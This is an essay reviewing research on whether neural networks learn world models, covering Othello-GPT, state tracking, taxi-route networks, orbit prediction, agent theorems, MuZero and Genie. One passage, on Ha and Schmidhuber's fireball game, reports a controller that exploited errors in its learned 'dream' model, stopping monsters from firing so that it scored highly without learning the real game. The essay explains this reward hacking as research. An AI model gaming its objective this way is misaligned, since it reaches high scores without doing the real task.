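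Later work has found more such rules. According to Cao and colleagues, Singh and colleagues described each neuron by if-then conditions on the board, and found that the neurons that detect trapped discs are mostly in layers 5 and 6. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also describes replications with networks of other sizes, in which even a single-layer network had a linear record of the board, though deeper networks had a clearer one.

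Critics take findings like these as evidence against a world model. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models probably learn bags of heuristics for predicting tokens, which leaves them with a superficial understanding of reality. But a commenter on the 2024 post suggested that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this kind of network can do. A network that handles every square at the same time needs a separate copy of the rule for trapping discs for each place where it might apply, while an ordinary program can loop over the board and apply one copy of the rule.

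That would take 960 copies, one for each pattern that makes a move legal. A new disc can trap between one and six discs in any of eight directions, and 960 combinations of square, direction and number fit on the board, leaving out the four centre squares because they are never empty. A move is legal exactly when its square is empty and at least one of that square's patterns is present. These 960 small rules therefore determine which moves are legal on every possible arrangement of discs. There are about 7 × 10^29 arrangements, though many can't arise in play.

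There are far fewer rules than boards, so the collection isn't a list of stored answers, just as Levesque's adding pamphlet isn't. A network that uses many local rules may therefore still have a model. That depends on whether the rules together give correct answers in cases that are new to the network.

The critics have a better argument about the quality of the network's rules. The 960 patterns are exact, but training only requires a heuristic to be right often enough. A network whose rules suit its training games may fail on unusual ones, and Cao and colleagues cite tests by Vafa and colleagues in which the championship version failed in this way. Even the version trained on random games gets less reliable as a game goes on. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to every illegal move, rather than checking only its top choice, and found that the total rises to about 7 per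 cent by move 58.

A collection of copies is also hard to change. To find which moves would be legal if diagonal lines didn't count, a programmer could alter a line or two of an ordinary program, but would have to find and delete 328 of the 960 patterns in the list. A researcher can edit Othello-GPT's board and get sensible answers about a different position, but the rules of the game are as fixed in its weights as the planets' periods are in an orrery's gears.

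### Kept up to date, or worked out when needed

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the game's dynamics, the process that turns each board into the next, as the target of Othello-GPT's internal model. But a network could produce the right board after every move by computing it from the full list of moves each time, without ever updating the previous board.

Othello-GPT's design makes it more likely that the network redraws the board at each move than that it updates the previous board. At each move, a layer can use only what lower layers have produced for that move and earlier ones. If the network updated the previous board each time, it would have to compute each new board one layer higher than the last, so a full game would need about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. Nanda and colleagues found that the network records which discs have just been flipped,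 which step-by-step updating would require, but they point out that it can't apply those changes one after another through the whole game.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how networks get around this limit. They trained language models to give the order of a set of objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. For example, three cards might start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two cards, then the last two, then the first two again and then the last two again gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB in turn. But the first and second swaps together move the front card to the back, and so do the third and fourth. Moving the front card to the back twice turns ABC into CAB without passing through BAC or CBA.

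Combining neighbouring changes takes far fewer layers than simulating them step by step. A hundred changes take seven rounds, shrinking to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1. The researchers altered a network's input, then restored parts of its original activity to see which parts still mattered at each layer. The results fitted the combining method and showed no sign of step-by-step simulation.

Some of the networks also used a shortcut, tracking whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Each final order can be reached only by an odd number of swaps or only by an even number, so this rules out half the orders, 60 out of 120 for five objects. Networks that used the shortcut generally did worse on long sequences. Both kinds of network did well up to about the lengths they had trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply.

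In an orrery, the planets pass through every position between today and the date of interest. These networks work more like a person who calculates the total motion first and applies it once. They do contain a rule for change, which a map lacks. The researchers leave open whether language models use the same method for ordinary text.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, give some reason to doubt that networks keep track of the whole situation a text describes. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes and then change them with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." Each text ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the network has to complete. At that last word, probes of CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights, could tell whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, compared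 with about 50 per cent for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The network had gathered the contents of one box, but the probes could not reliably read the contents of the others.

The researchers also searched earlier layers for earlier versions of the box's contents, which should be there if the network applied the changes in order, but found none. The network seems to collect the relevant objects all at once when the question arrives. It handles removals especially crudely, by attaching a tag to the removed object that suppresses it everywhere. Such a tag should cause trouble if someone takes a jar out of one box and later puts it in another. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict several kinds of mistake, confirmed that the models made them, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the tag.

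Othello-GPT and CodeLlama each work out roughly as much of the state as their next prediction requires. The next legal move can depend on any part of the board, so Othello-GPT needs the whole board after every move, while CodeLlama needs only one box, and only at the end. The box texts also name every object that moves, so CodeLlama can find the answer by looking back, whereas a list of Othello moves leaves out the discs that change colour.

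### Between a map and an orrery

In August 2024, Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries, and Mitchell placed them similarly. She compared the place and date coordinates to maps, and said that the ability to follow who is doing what in a story might be like an orrery, because it tracks some motion without representing causes in the wider world. She knew of little evidence for anything like a simulator.

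The newer results support a position in between, though exactly where depends on the task. Othello-GPT gives the right board for almost any legal list of moves, so from outside it behaves much like an orrery. CodeLlama's treatment of the boxes is closer to consulting a list of notes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into four levels. In the first, a variable gets a value and keeps it. In the second, a later line can replace the value. In the third, the new value depends on the old one, as when a switch is flipped. The fourth covers every kind of tracking with a finite number of states, including shuffles of five objects. None of the pretrained models tested, including closed models from leading companies, reliably solved the third level.

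That third level most needs an orrery. A reader who comes to "the switch is now on" can ignore everything before it, but one who comes to "flip the switch" must have carried the earlier state forward or must count the flips.

An orrery can also show future positions, while the networks discussed so far have only worked out the present from the past. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found some evidence that a chess program looks ahead. Their paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reports that Leela Chess Zero represents good moves later in the game, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on those representations. But Leela differs from a network that learned to continue text, because it receives the current board as input and learned to play well.

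### Turning the crank in writing

A language model can work around the limit set by its fixed number of layers by writing down intermediate steps. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so on the next pass the first layer can use a result that took all the layers to produce. Tang and colleagues cite several studies that found that writing steps down eases this limit.

Suppose a network writes out the whole Othello board after each move. To write the next board, it needs only the last board and the new move, so each step is a single update however long the game has lasted. The program that runs the network feeds each written symbol back in, much as a person turns the crank of an orrery. Together, the network and the program are much more like an orrery than the network alone, because they carry one state into the next and anyone can read the states along the way.

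It also has an orrery's drawbacks. The work grows with every step, and writing 64 squares after each of 60 moves takes 3,840 symbols. Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. If each update is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of getting through 60 moves without one is 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it is about 94 per cent. A small error can matter much sooner here than in Huygens's machine, where Saturn drifted by a fraction of a degree in a century, because a single disc of the wrong colour can make the next move illegal.

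## New questions put to trained networks: city routes and planetary orbits

A person with a map of Manhattan can find a route across the city, and can find another after a wrong turn. A network trained on taxi routes may be unable to reroute after a wrong turn, because it was never trained to do so. Researchers have therefore begun to test networks on questions that differ from those in their training. Street directions and planetary orbits suit these tests because the answers are easy to check.

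### Two routes to one junction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its tests on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. The theorem applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, provided the description doesn't list the same state twice.

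Suppose a two-way street runs along three sides of a block. It starts at junction A in the north-west corner, goes east to B, south to C and west to D. No street joins D to A.

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A | East (to B) |
| B | West (to A), south (to C) |
| C | North (to B), west (to D) |
| D | East (to C) |

One taxi starts at A and goes east, then south. Another starts at D and goes east. Both are now at C, so a network that has learned the street plan should allow the same continuations for both. If it allows "north, west" for the first taxi but not for the second, it is treating C as two different junctions.

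The only legal turn at A or D is east, so the next turn alone doesn't distinguish the two junctions. The turn after that does, because "east, south" is legal from A but not from D, where east leads to C and no street goes south from C.

A test that checks only the next turn can therefore miss a lot. Suppose a network always suggests east at A and D, and west at B and C. Every suggestion is legal, but the network only has to track which side of the block the taxi is on. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

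The researchers' compression measure compares two routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination. The network generates 30 continuations of the first route. The pair passes only if the network also gives every turn in all 30 continuations a probability above 1 per cent when they follow the second route.

Their distinction measures use routes to two different junctions. Recall is the share of the true differences in legal continuations that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true. In the small plan, two continuations of up to five moves are legal from A and become illegal from D only at their last turn: "east, south" and "east, west, east, south". Suppose a network correctly allows the first from A but not from D, but allows the second from both. Its recall is 1/2. If it also allows "east, north" from A but not from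 D, when the reverse is correct, only one of its two differences is true, so its precision is also 1/2.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on routes through Manhattan. They built the routes from a street plan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets and from records of where real taxi rides began and ended. The records don't include the turns, so the researchers generated those in three ways: by following the shortest path, by following the shortest path after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and by choosing turns at random. Each training sequence gave only the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, so the networks had no access to the street plan.

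On ordinary questions they did very well. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. The other measures were much less flattering:

| Training rides | Next turn legal | Probe finds current junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
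| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages for legal turns are rounded, and the true street plan would score 1 on each of the last three measures.

The researchers then drew the street map that each network's routes implied. For the random-walks network, they generated routes between 6,400 pairs of places. Their program used real streets wherever a route was legal and added false ones only where necessary. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers mislabelled a turn in some correct routes, so that the share of routes with errors matched the network's. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so scattered errors of this kind don't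 explain the network's map.

Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of rides that remained valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
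| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When they chose the legal turn that the network rated least likely, the last figure fell from 74 to 51.

This test put the taxi somewhere unexpected without closing any streets or changing the map, so it wasn't a counterfactual question about the city. A person with a printed map would have no trouble with it. But the shortest-paths network was trained only on taxis that were on the best route from their starting point. The random-walks network was trained on taxis that wandered, but it also had about 17 times as many weights and 39 times as much training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of its advantage came from training on wandering routes.

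The two versions of Othello-GPT also differed on these measures. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0. In another test, language models had to work out who sat where from a few clues about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored 0.21 for compression, because it often accepted a new clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set with the same meaning.

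### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walks network and concluded that it has a highly faithful map after all. For each junction, they found a pattern of activity that indicates the taxi is there. The pattern was at least 90 per cent accurate for 99.6 per cent of junctions. They also edited the activity to indicate that the taxi was next to its destination, and checked whether the network's next turn would reach the destination from there. It did so at least once for 99.3 per cent of the junctions they could test, though requiring only one success per junction is a lenient standard.

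To look for streets, they inserted the pattern for one junction, gave the network a turn to take, and recorded which junction's pattern then grew most. The correct neighbour's pattern grew most for 76.6 per cent of the streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent, which is far better than the tangled map suggested.

The network seems to update the taxi's position from one step to the next, which Othello-GPT probably doesn't do with its board. When the researchers erased the network's record of recent positions, they could read the current junction less accurately. Erasing its record of past turns didn't have this effect. Another part of the activity represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still produced legal turns but did badly at reaching distant places.

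According to Beckmann and colleagues, the illegal turns happen when the network loses track of which junction it is at. The network packs 4,516 junction patterns into a few hundred dimensions, so the patterns overlap. The pattern for the true junction is usually strong enough to stand out, but it weakens late in a ride that is still far from its destination. The network may then choose a turn that suits some other junction. Junctions with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups don't lead to an illegal turn.

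Training rarely included such rides, since the training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination and the pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. Even between these distant pairs, only 8.5 per cent of rides included an illegal turn. Strengthening the true junction's pattern or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely, which is good evidence for this explanation.

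The compression score of 0.50 also seems less damning given how strict the test is. A pair fails if any one of its 30 continuations fails, so half of all pairs would fail even if each continuation independently had only a 2.3 per cent chance of failing. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed, and in every pair they could read the correct shared junction from the network's activity after each route. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, making the continuations longer, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore partly reflects how hard the rest of the route is.

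A passenger may not care whether the driver gets lost because the map is bad or because he keeps losing his place on a good one. Earlier we counted the work of model and reader together, and we have to judge their accuracy together too if we are asking what a network can be used for. But the cause matters to anyone who wants to repair the network. The defence also rests on a close study of one network. The two networks trained on shortest paths did far worse on every new measure, and their maps may really be incoherent.

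Changing the training can help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores on the same taxi data when a network learns to predict several turns ahead instead of one. A further change to the training also made the network's routes more robust to detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changes both the training and the network's shape. Because extra layers help a network keep track of a position, it uses 48 narrow layers instead of the 12 wider ones in the smaller original.

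### From orbits to forces

Street directions test whether a network has learned fixed facts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of motion. Kepler's rules are enough to predict where a planet will be, but finding the force on it requires Newton's law.

A network with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Each system had a star with between half and five times the Sun's mass and up to ten planets, which followed ellipses and didn't pull on one another. In new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

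The researchers then trained the network further on a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on the planet. Many rules can fit a few examples, so a network's predictions for new cases indicate which rules it tends to learn. Vafa and colleagues call this tendency its inductive bias.

Positions alone don't determine the force. A planet twice as heavy feels twice the force but follows practically the same orbit, as long as the star is much heavier than either planet. So when the researchers tested predictions of the force's size, they included two true forces from each test orbit among the training examples. Someone who knows Newton's law could calculate the orbit's other forces from these, because the masses don't change during an orbit, so the force multiplied by the squared distance stays the same.

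In one example from the study, a star at (0, 0) pulls on a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) with a force of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance between them is 26.06² + 7.01² = 728.3, and multiplying it by the force gives 0.02118. At (−20.28, −15.66), the planet's squared distance from the star is 656.5, so the force must be 0.02118/656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

The network's forces were poor. To see whether they followed any law, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems. In these formulas, r is the distance and m₁ and m₂ are the two masses:

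| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The program could combine sines, cosines and exponentials, and it returns its best attempt even when the numbers follow no simple rule, so the formulas shouldn't be taken as laws the network had adopted. But the program was capable of finding Newton's law, and did so in all five samples when the forces came from a simple method that had access to the true masses and distances.

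A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better. Both bodies in such a pair visibly move, so their positions contain more information about the masses. The best formula for the network's forces was m₁/e^r.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't retrain these models, so for each of five solar systems they supplied 450 positions and 10 of the forces in the prompt, and asked for the remaining forces. The prompt said that a planet was orbiting a sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the small network's. Newton's law was surely in the training text of all three models. They may have failed to recognise that it applied, or they may have made mistakes over hundreds of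 calculations. Five solar systems are too few to conclude much about these models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

What a network learns from prediction can still help with other questions. In the same study, a network trained to predict Othello moves was then trained to predict whether black or white had more discs. It was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network trained from scratch. But when the researchers trained such networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors and still gave exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks had kept enough information about the board for their original task of predicting moves.

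### Kepler's way and Newton's way

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the network's deeper layers lost information about speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and came to rely on constants such as mass during this training. They recommend leaving the network unchanged and fitting a linear probe. In their tests on orbits and fluids, such probes could recover physical quantities, including gravity's inverse-square pattern, with correlations above 0.90, while further training could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

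Probing and retraining test different things. Vafa and colleagues are right that a probe can't show that the network relies on what the probe recovers. Their own method tests whether the network can apply its knowledge in a new way after a particular kind of retraining. If a probe fitted to a few orbits gives correct forces for new ones, someone who has the probe can use the network as a model of forces, even if the network fails the retraining test.

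In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead traced the failure to choices made in the original training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring bins were at first as unrelated as distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from those lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The network could hardly calculate an inverse-square force without accurate distances, though it may have stored them in a form that a linear probe misses.

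Using the coordinates directly solved this problem, but small errors built up from one prediction to the next, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added random errors to the earlier positions during training, which made the network less sensitive to them. Its predictions were then more accurate than those of the networks that used bins.

They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law needs only two. Over a short time step Δt:

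next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet is circling a star at distance 1, where the star's pull gives it an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). Without gravity it would go on to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle. A follower of Kepler would instead use many past positions to work out the shape of the ellipse, then find the next position along it.

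| Past positions the network could see | How well a probe recovered the force (R²) | How well a probe recovered the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given more past positions also predicted more accurately over many steps, because fitting an ellipse to a hundred points averages out small errors. Training a network only to predict orbits therefore need not lead it to learn Newton's law, and it may predict more accurately without doing so.

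The evidence that the short-view network computes forces has a weakness, because a linear probe could recover both components of the acceleration even if the network never represented force separately. By the equation above, each component is a weighted sum of three successive positions, and the network receives two of these and has to produce the third. Components recovered this way would fail the condition that Li and colleagues called "emergent". This explanation doesn't account for a probe recovering the overall size of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions.

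The remedy also depends on a simplification Liu and colleagues made, which was to use the same star in every orbit. In the original study the stars' masses varied, and a network would need at least three positions to work out a star's mass, because two reveal only where the planet is and how fast it is moving. If the star were made heavier, the two-position network would keep using the old gravitational pull, while the network with a hundred positions could at least detect that the planet was moving differently. This counts against Liu and colleagues' speculation that only a Newton-like network could cope with situations unlike its training.

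These studies show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee useful answers to closely related questions, and that the outcome can depend on how researchers represent coordinates. They can't show how often large language models have the same problem, because the orbit networks were trained only on coordinates, while a language model is trained on text about forces and can write out a calculation step by step.

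### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent is any system that chooses actions to reach goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, someone can work out from its choices how its world behaves.

Their proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. Each action moves the world to a new state with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90 per cent as often.

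The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7. We tell it either to turn left and then have the door open at least k times in ten pushes, or to turn right and have it open fewer than k times. When k is 7, the first alternative has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a perfect robot turns left. When k is 8, the chance is 38 per cent, so it turns right. Someone who knew nothing about the door could conclude from these two turns that its probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the same method would narrow the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

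For a transition whose true probability is P, Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. If P is only 0.001, the limit is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so a capable agent may know very little about rare events. And if an agent pursues only goals that its next action can achieve, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals.

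*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't observe everything. It also assumes less ability on the agents' part.

The theorem is compatible with Ned Block's argument that a machine could behave perfectly while only looking up its answers. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every possible history would meet the theorem's conditions. Anyone could use either-or goals to recover the probabilities from it, because whoever filled it in had to take them into account. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

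On Andreas's account, the amount of work the questioner does also matters. A world with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and each needs its own series of either-or goals. Someone who works through them all has a model that can predict the results of any plan. But they built that model themselves, and the agent may contain nothing that would have made the job easier.

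The recovered probabilities describe the world as it is, so they can be used to predict what would happen from a different starting state or after different actions, but not if the world worked differently. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changed surroundings than to pursue new goals in familiar ones.

The theorem also implies little about agents that are good at only some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent isn't reliably competent, a false model of the world can account for its choices as well as the true one. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) describes an agent that has three actions but compares only two of them. Its model of the world is exactly right about everything that happens to it, but an observer can learn nothing about the third action from its behaviour, however long they watch.

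Watching ordinary taxi rides has the same limitation, because the shortest-paths network looks excellent until someone forces it off its route. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network correctly predicts the legal turns after every possible route, it has recovered the street plan, in the sense that it allows exactly the legal routes. But nobody can check every route, and a sample only lets researchers judge how likely the network is to be right about the rest. Levesque's counting argument helps with that judgement, since a network with far fewer weights than there are routes can't have stored an answer for each. To establish that the network uses a map, however, researchers have to change something inside it, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they moved the taxi.

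## Networks that generate the next scene

Richens and colleagues worked out from an agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each new state. Many researchers instead train a network, which they call a world model, to predict the next state directly. Some of these networks predict it as a short list of numbers that a program uses for planning, while others predict it as the next frame of a video that a person can move around in.

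### From a state and an action to the next state

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, report that researchers in reinforcement learning often define a world model narrowly, as two learned functions:

T(next state | current state, action)

R(reward | current state, action)

T gives the probability of each possible next state, and R predicts the reward. Suppose a robot that tries to move one square east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. To predict the outcome of a plan, a program applies T once per move and feeds each predicted state back in. The chance that the robot gets three squares east in three moves is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

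Finding the best plan takes far more work than predicting the result of one. A robot with four possible moves has 4^10 = 1,048,576 plans of ten moves. Predicting the result of one plan takes ten applications of T, and doing so separately for every plan takes about ten million.

The user of such a model can choose the starting state and the actions but can't change T. This gives the user more freedom than an orrery's crank but less than a gravity simulator. *DreamTest* (2026) uses this freedom to look for situations in which a trained agent would fail. Its network takes a description of the starting conditions, imitates the agent's actions and predicts whether the run will end in failure, so researchers can test conditions without running the real environment.

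### Learning to dodge fireballs in a dream

Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with a predictive "world model" attached in 1990, but the name caught on after Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the idea to two video games. Their system had three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into a list of numbers, z (32 of them in a car-racing game). A memory network kept a running record, h, of what had happened so far, and used it to predict the next list after an action a:

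P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

The controller chose each action from a weighted sum of the numbers in z and h. It had 867 weights, while the other two parts together had about 4.8 million. Those two parts had learned from 10,000 games of random play, without any information about the score.

In the racing game, the controller averaged 906 points with both z and h, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. With z alone it averaged 632 and wobbled on sharp corners, presumably because z encodes only one frame, which doesn't show how fast the car is moving. The controller read h, which already contained information about what was likely to come next, so it could make each decision with very little computation and without using the memory network to imagine a whole stretch of road.

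In the other game, the player has to dodge fireballs. This time Ha and Schmidhuber replaced the game with the memory network, which also predicted whether the player had died. They fed each predicted z back in as if it were a real frame, trained the controller inside this "dream", and then tested it in the real game.

The controller found ways to cheat. It learned to move so that the dream's monsters never fired, or so that fireballs vanished as they formed, and neither trick worked in the real game. Access to h made this easier, because it was like letting a player see the game engine's memory. To make cheating harder, the researchers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the predictions more random. The table gives the average number of steps the player survived, out of a maximum of 2,100:

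| Temperature | In the dream | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play in the real game lasted 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired, so the controller did almost perfectly in the dream and learned nothing useful. Results at the higher temperatures varied widely from game to game, but the controller trained at 1.15 comfortably beat the 750 steps needed to solve the game.

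The controller was searching for whichever actions gave the best result, and such a search tends to find the places where the model is wrong in the searcher's favour. A model that is accurate on ordinary play can therefore be a bad one for maximising a score. An astronomer who uses an orrery to find the date of an eclipse doesn't run into this problem, because she doesn't prefer one date to another.

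### MuZero keeps only what planning needs

The vision and memory networks spent much of their effort on appearances, and still couldn't keep track of how many monsters there were. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), doesn't predict pictures at all. One function turns what the agent has observed into a hidden state, s₀. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined action and gives the next hidden state and the reward. A third looks at a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising and how well things will turn out:

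s₀ = h(observations)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

Here h is a function, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber use h for the running record. Before each move in a board game, MuZero applies g and f to hundreds of imagined continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. Training adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, actions and outcomes match those from games it has played and searches it has run. MuZero plays chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, even though its training doesn't require s to look like a board and nobody gives it the rules that govern the imagined moves.

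If clouds drift across a game's screen without affecting play, a network that draws the next frame must keep track of them, but MuZero can ignore them. A planning program can use MuZero to immediately estimate how good it would be to move left and then jump. But nobody can use MuZero to find out where a cloud will be, and finding out where the player is would take a probe, which might not work.

Even MuZero's estimates of how well a plan will turn out have limits. Jinke He and colleagues found in 2023 that its model doesn't reliably evaluate ways of playing that differ from those it learned from. The taxi network trained on shortest paths had a similar weakness when a detour forced it off its route.

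### Drawing the next frame

By contrast, Google DeepMind's Genie systems predict nearly everything a viewer would see. A user types a description, such as a canyon in Iceland with a river at the bottom, and then moves through the scene with a keyboard. The network generates the scene one frame at a time from the description, the user's actions and the frames it has already produced (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). It runs at 24 frames per second, so it has about 42 milliseconds to generate the 1,280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels in each frame.

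Genie 3 generates each frame from earlier frames rather than drawing it from a three-dimensional layout. If a user turns away from a tree and turns back 60 seconds later, the network has to recover the tree's place and appearance from what it generated 1,440 frames earlier. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, but that the network's visual memory goes back only about one minute. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, which covers a talk Google gave to game developers, reports that scenes lose coherence after about a minute.

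Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. It adds sound and speech and lets users change a scene by typing while they explore it. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says users can interact continuously for a few minutes, but that details and objects can drift in longer sessions, after several edits or as the user moves around. When Google released Genie 4 to subscribers in November, sessions lasted only about a minute, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026). The same subscribers could explore a Genie 3 scene for up to three minutes.

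A gravity simulator also accumulates errors, but its planets don't disappear. Its 54 numbers always include Saturn's position, even if no one has looked at Saturn recently.

### Turning left, measuring a wall and halving gravity

The easiest kind of question to put to Genie is "What would I see if I turned left?", because the user can press a key and see the answer almost immediately. If the user looked left a few seconds ago, the earlier frames determine the right answer. Otherwise, the network has to invent the view. That is fine in an imaginary castle, but a real street has a particular building on the left, and Google acknowledges that Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Genie may therefore be a reasonable model of streets in general but a poor model of any particular street.

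"How far is the wall?" takes more work, because Genie outputs a picture and not a distance. Suppose the user walks straight towards a window in the wall until it looks 25 per cent wider. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so if the wall was at distance D and the user walked a distance s:

D / (D − s) = 1.25, so D = 5s

The wall was five times as far away as the user walked. To convert this into metres, the user has to guess the scale from the size of a door or a person. The window must also keep its shape during the walk. If it drifts and looks only 20 per cent wider, the same calculation gives D = 6s, so a 4 per cent error in the width becomes a 20 per cent error in the distance.

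World Labs' Marble makes this question much easier to answer. It generates a scene's surfaces as well as its appearance, in a form that a physics program can use, so a program can look up the distance directly. World Labs warns that generated geometry can look right but have the wrong scale, so the answer can still be wrong.

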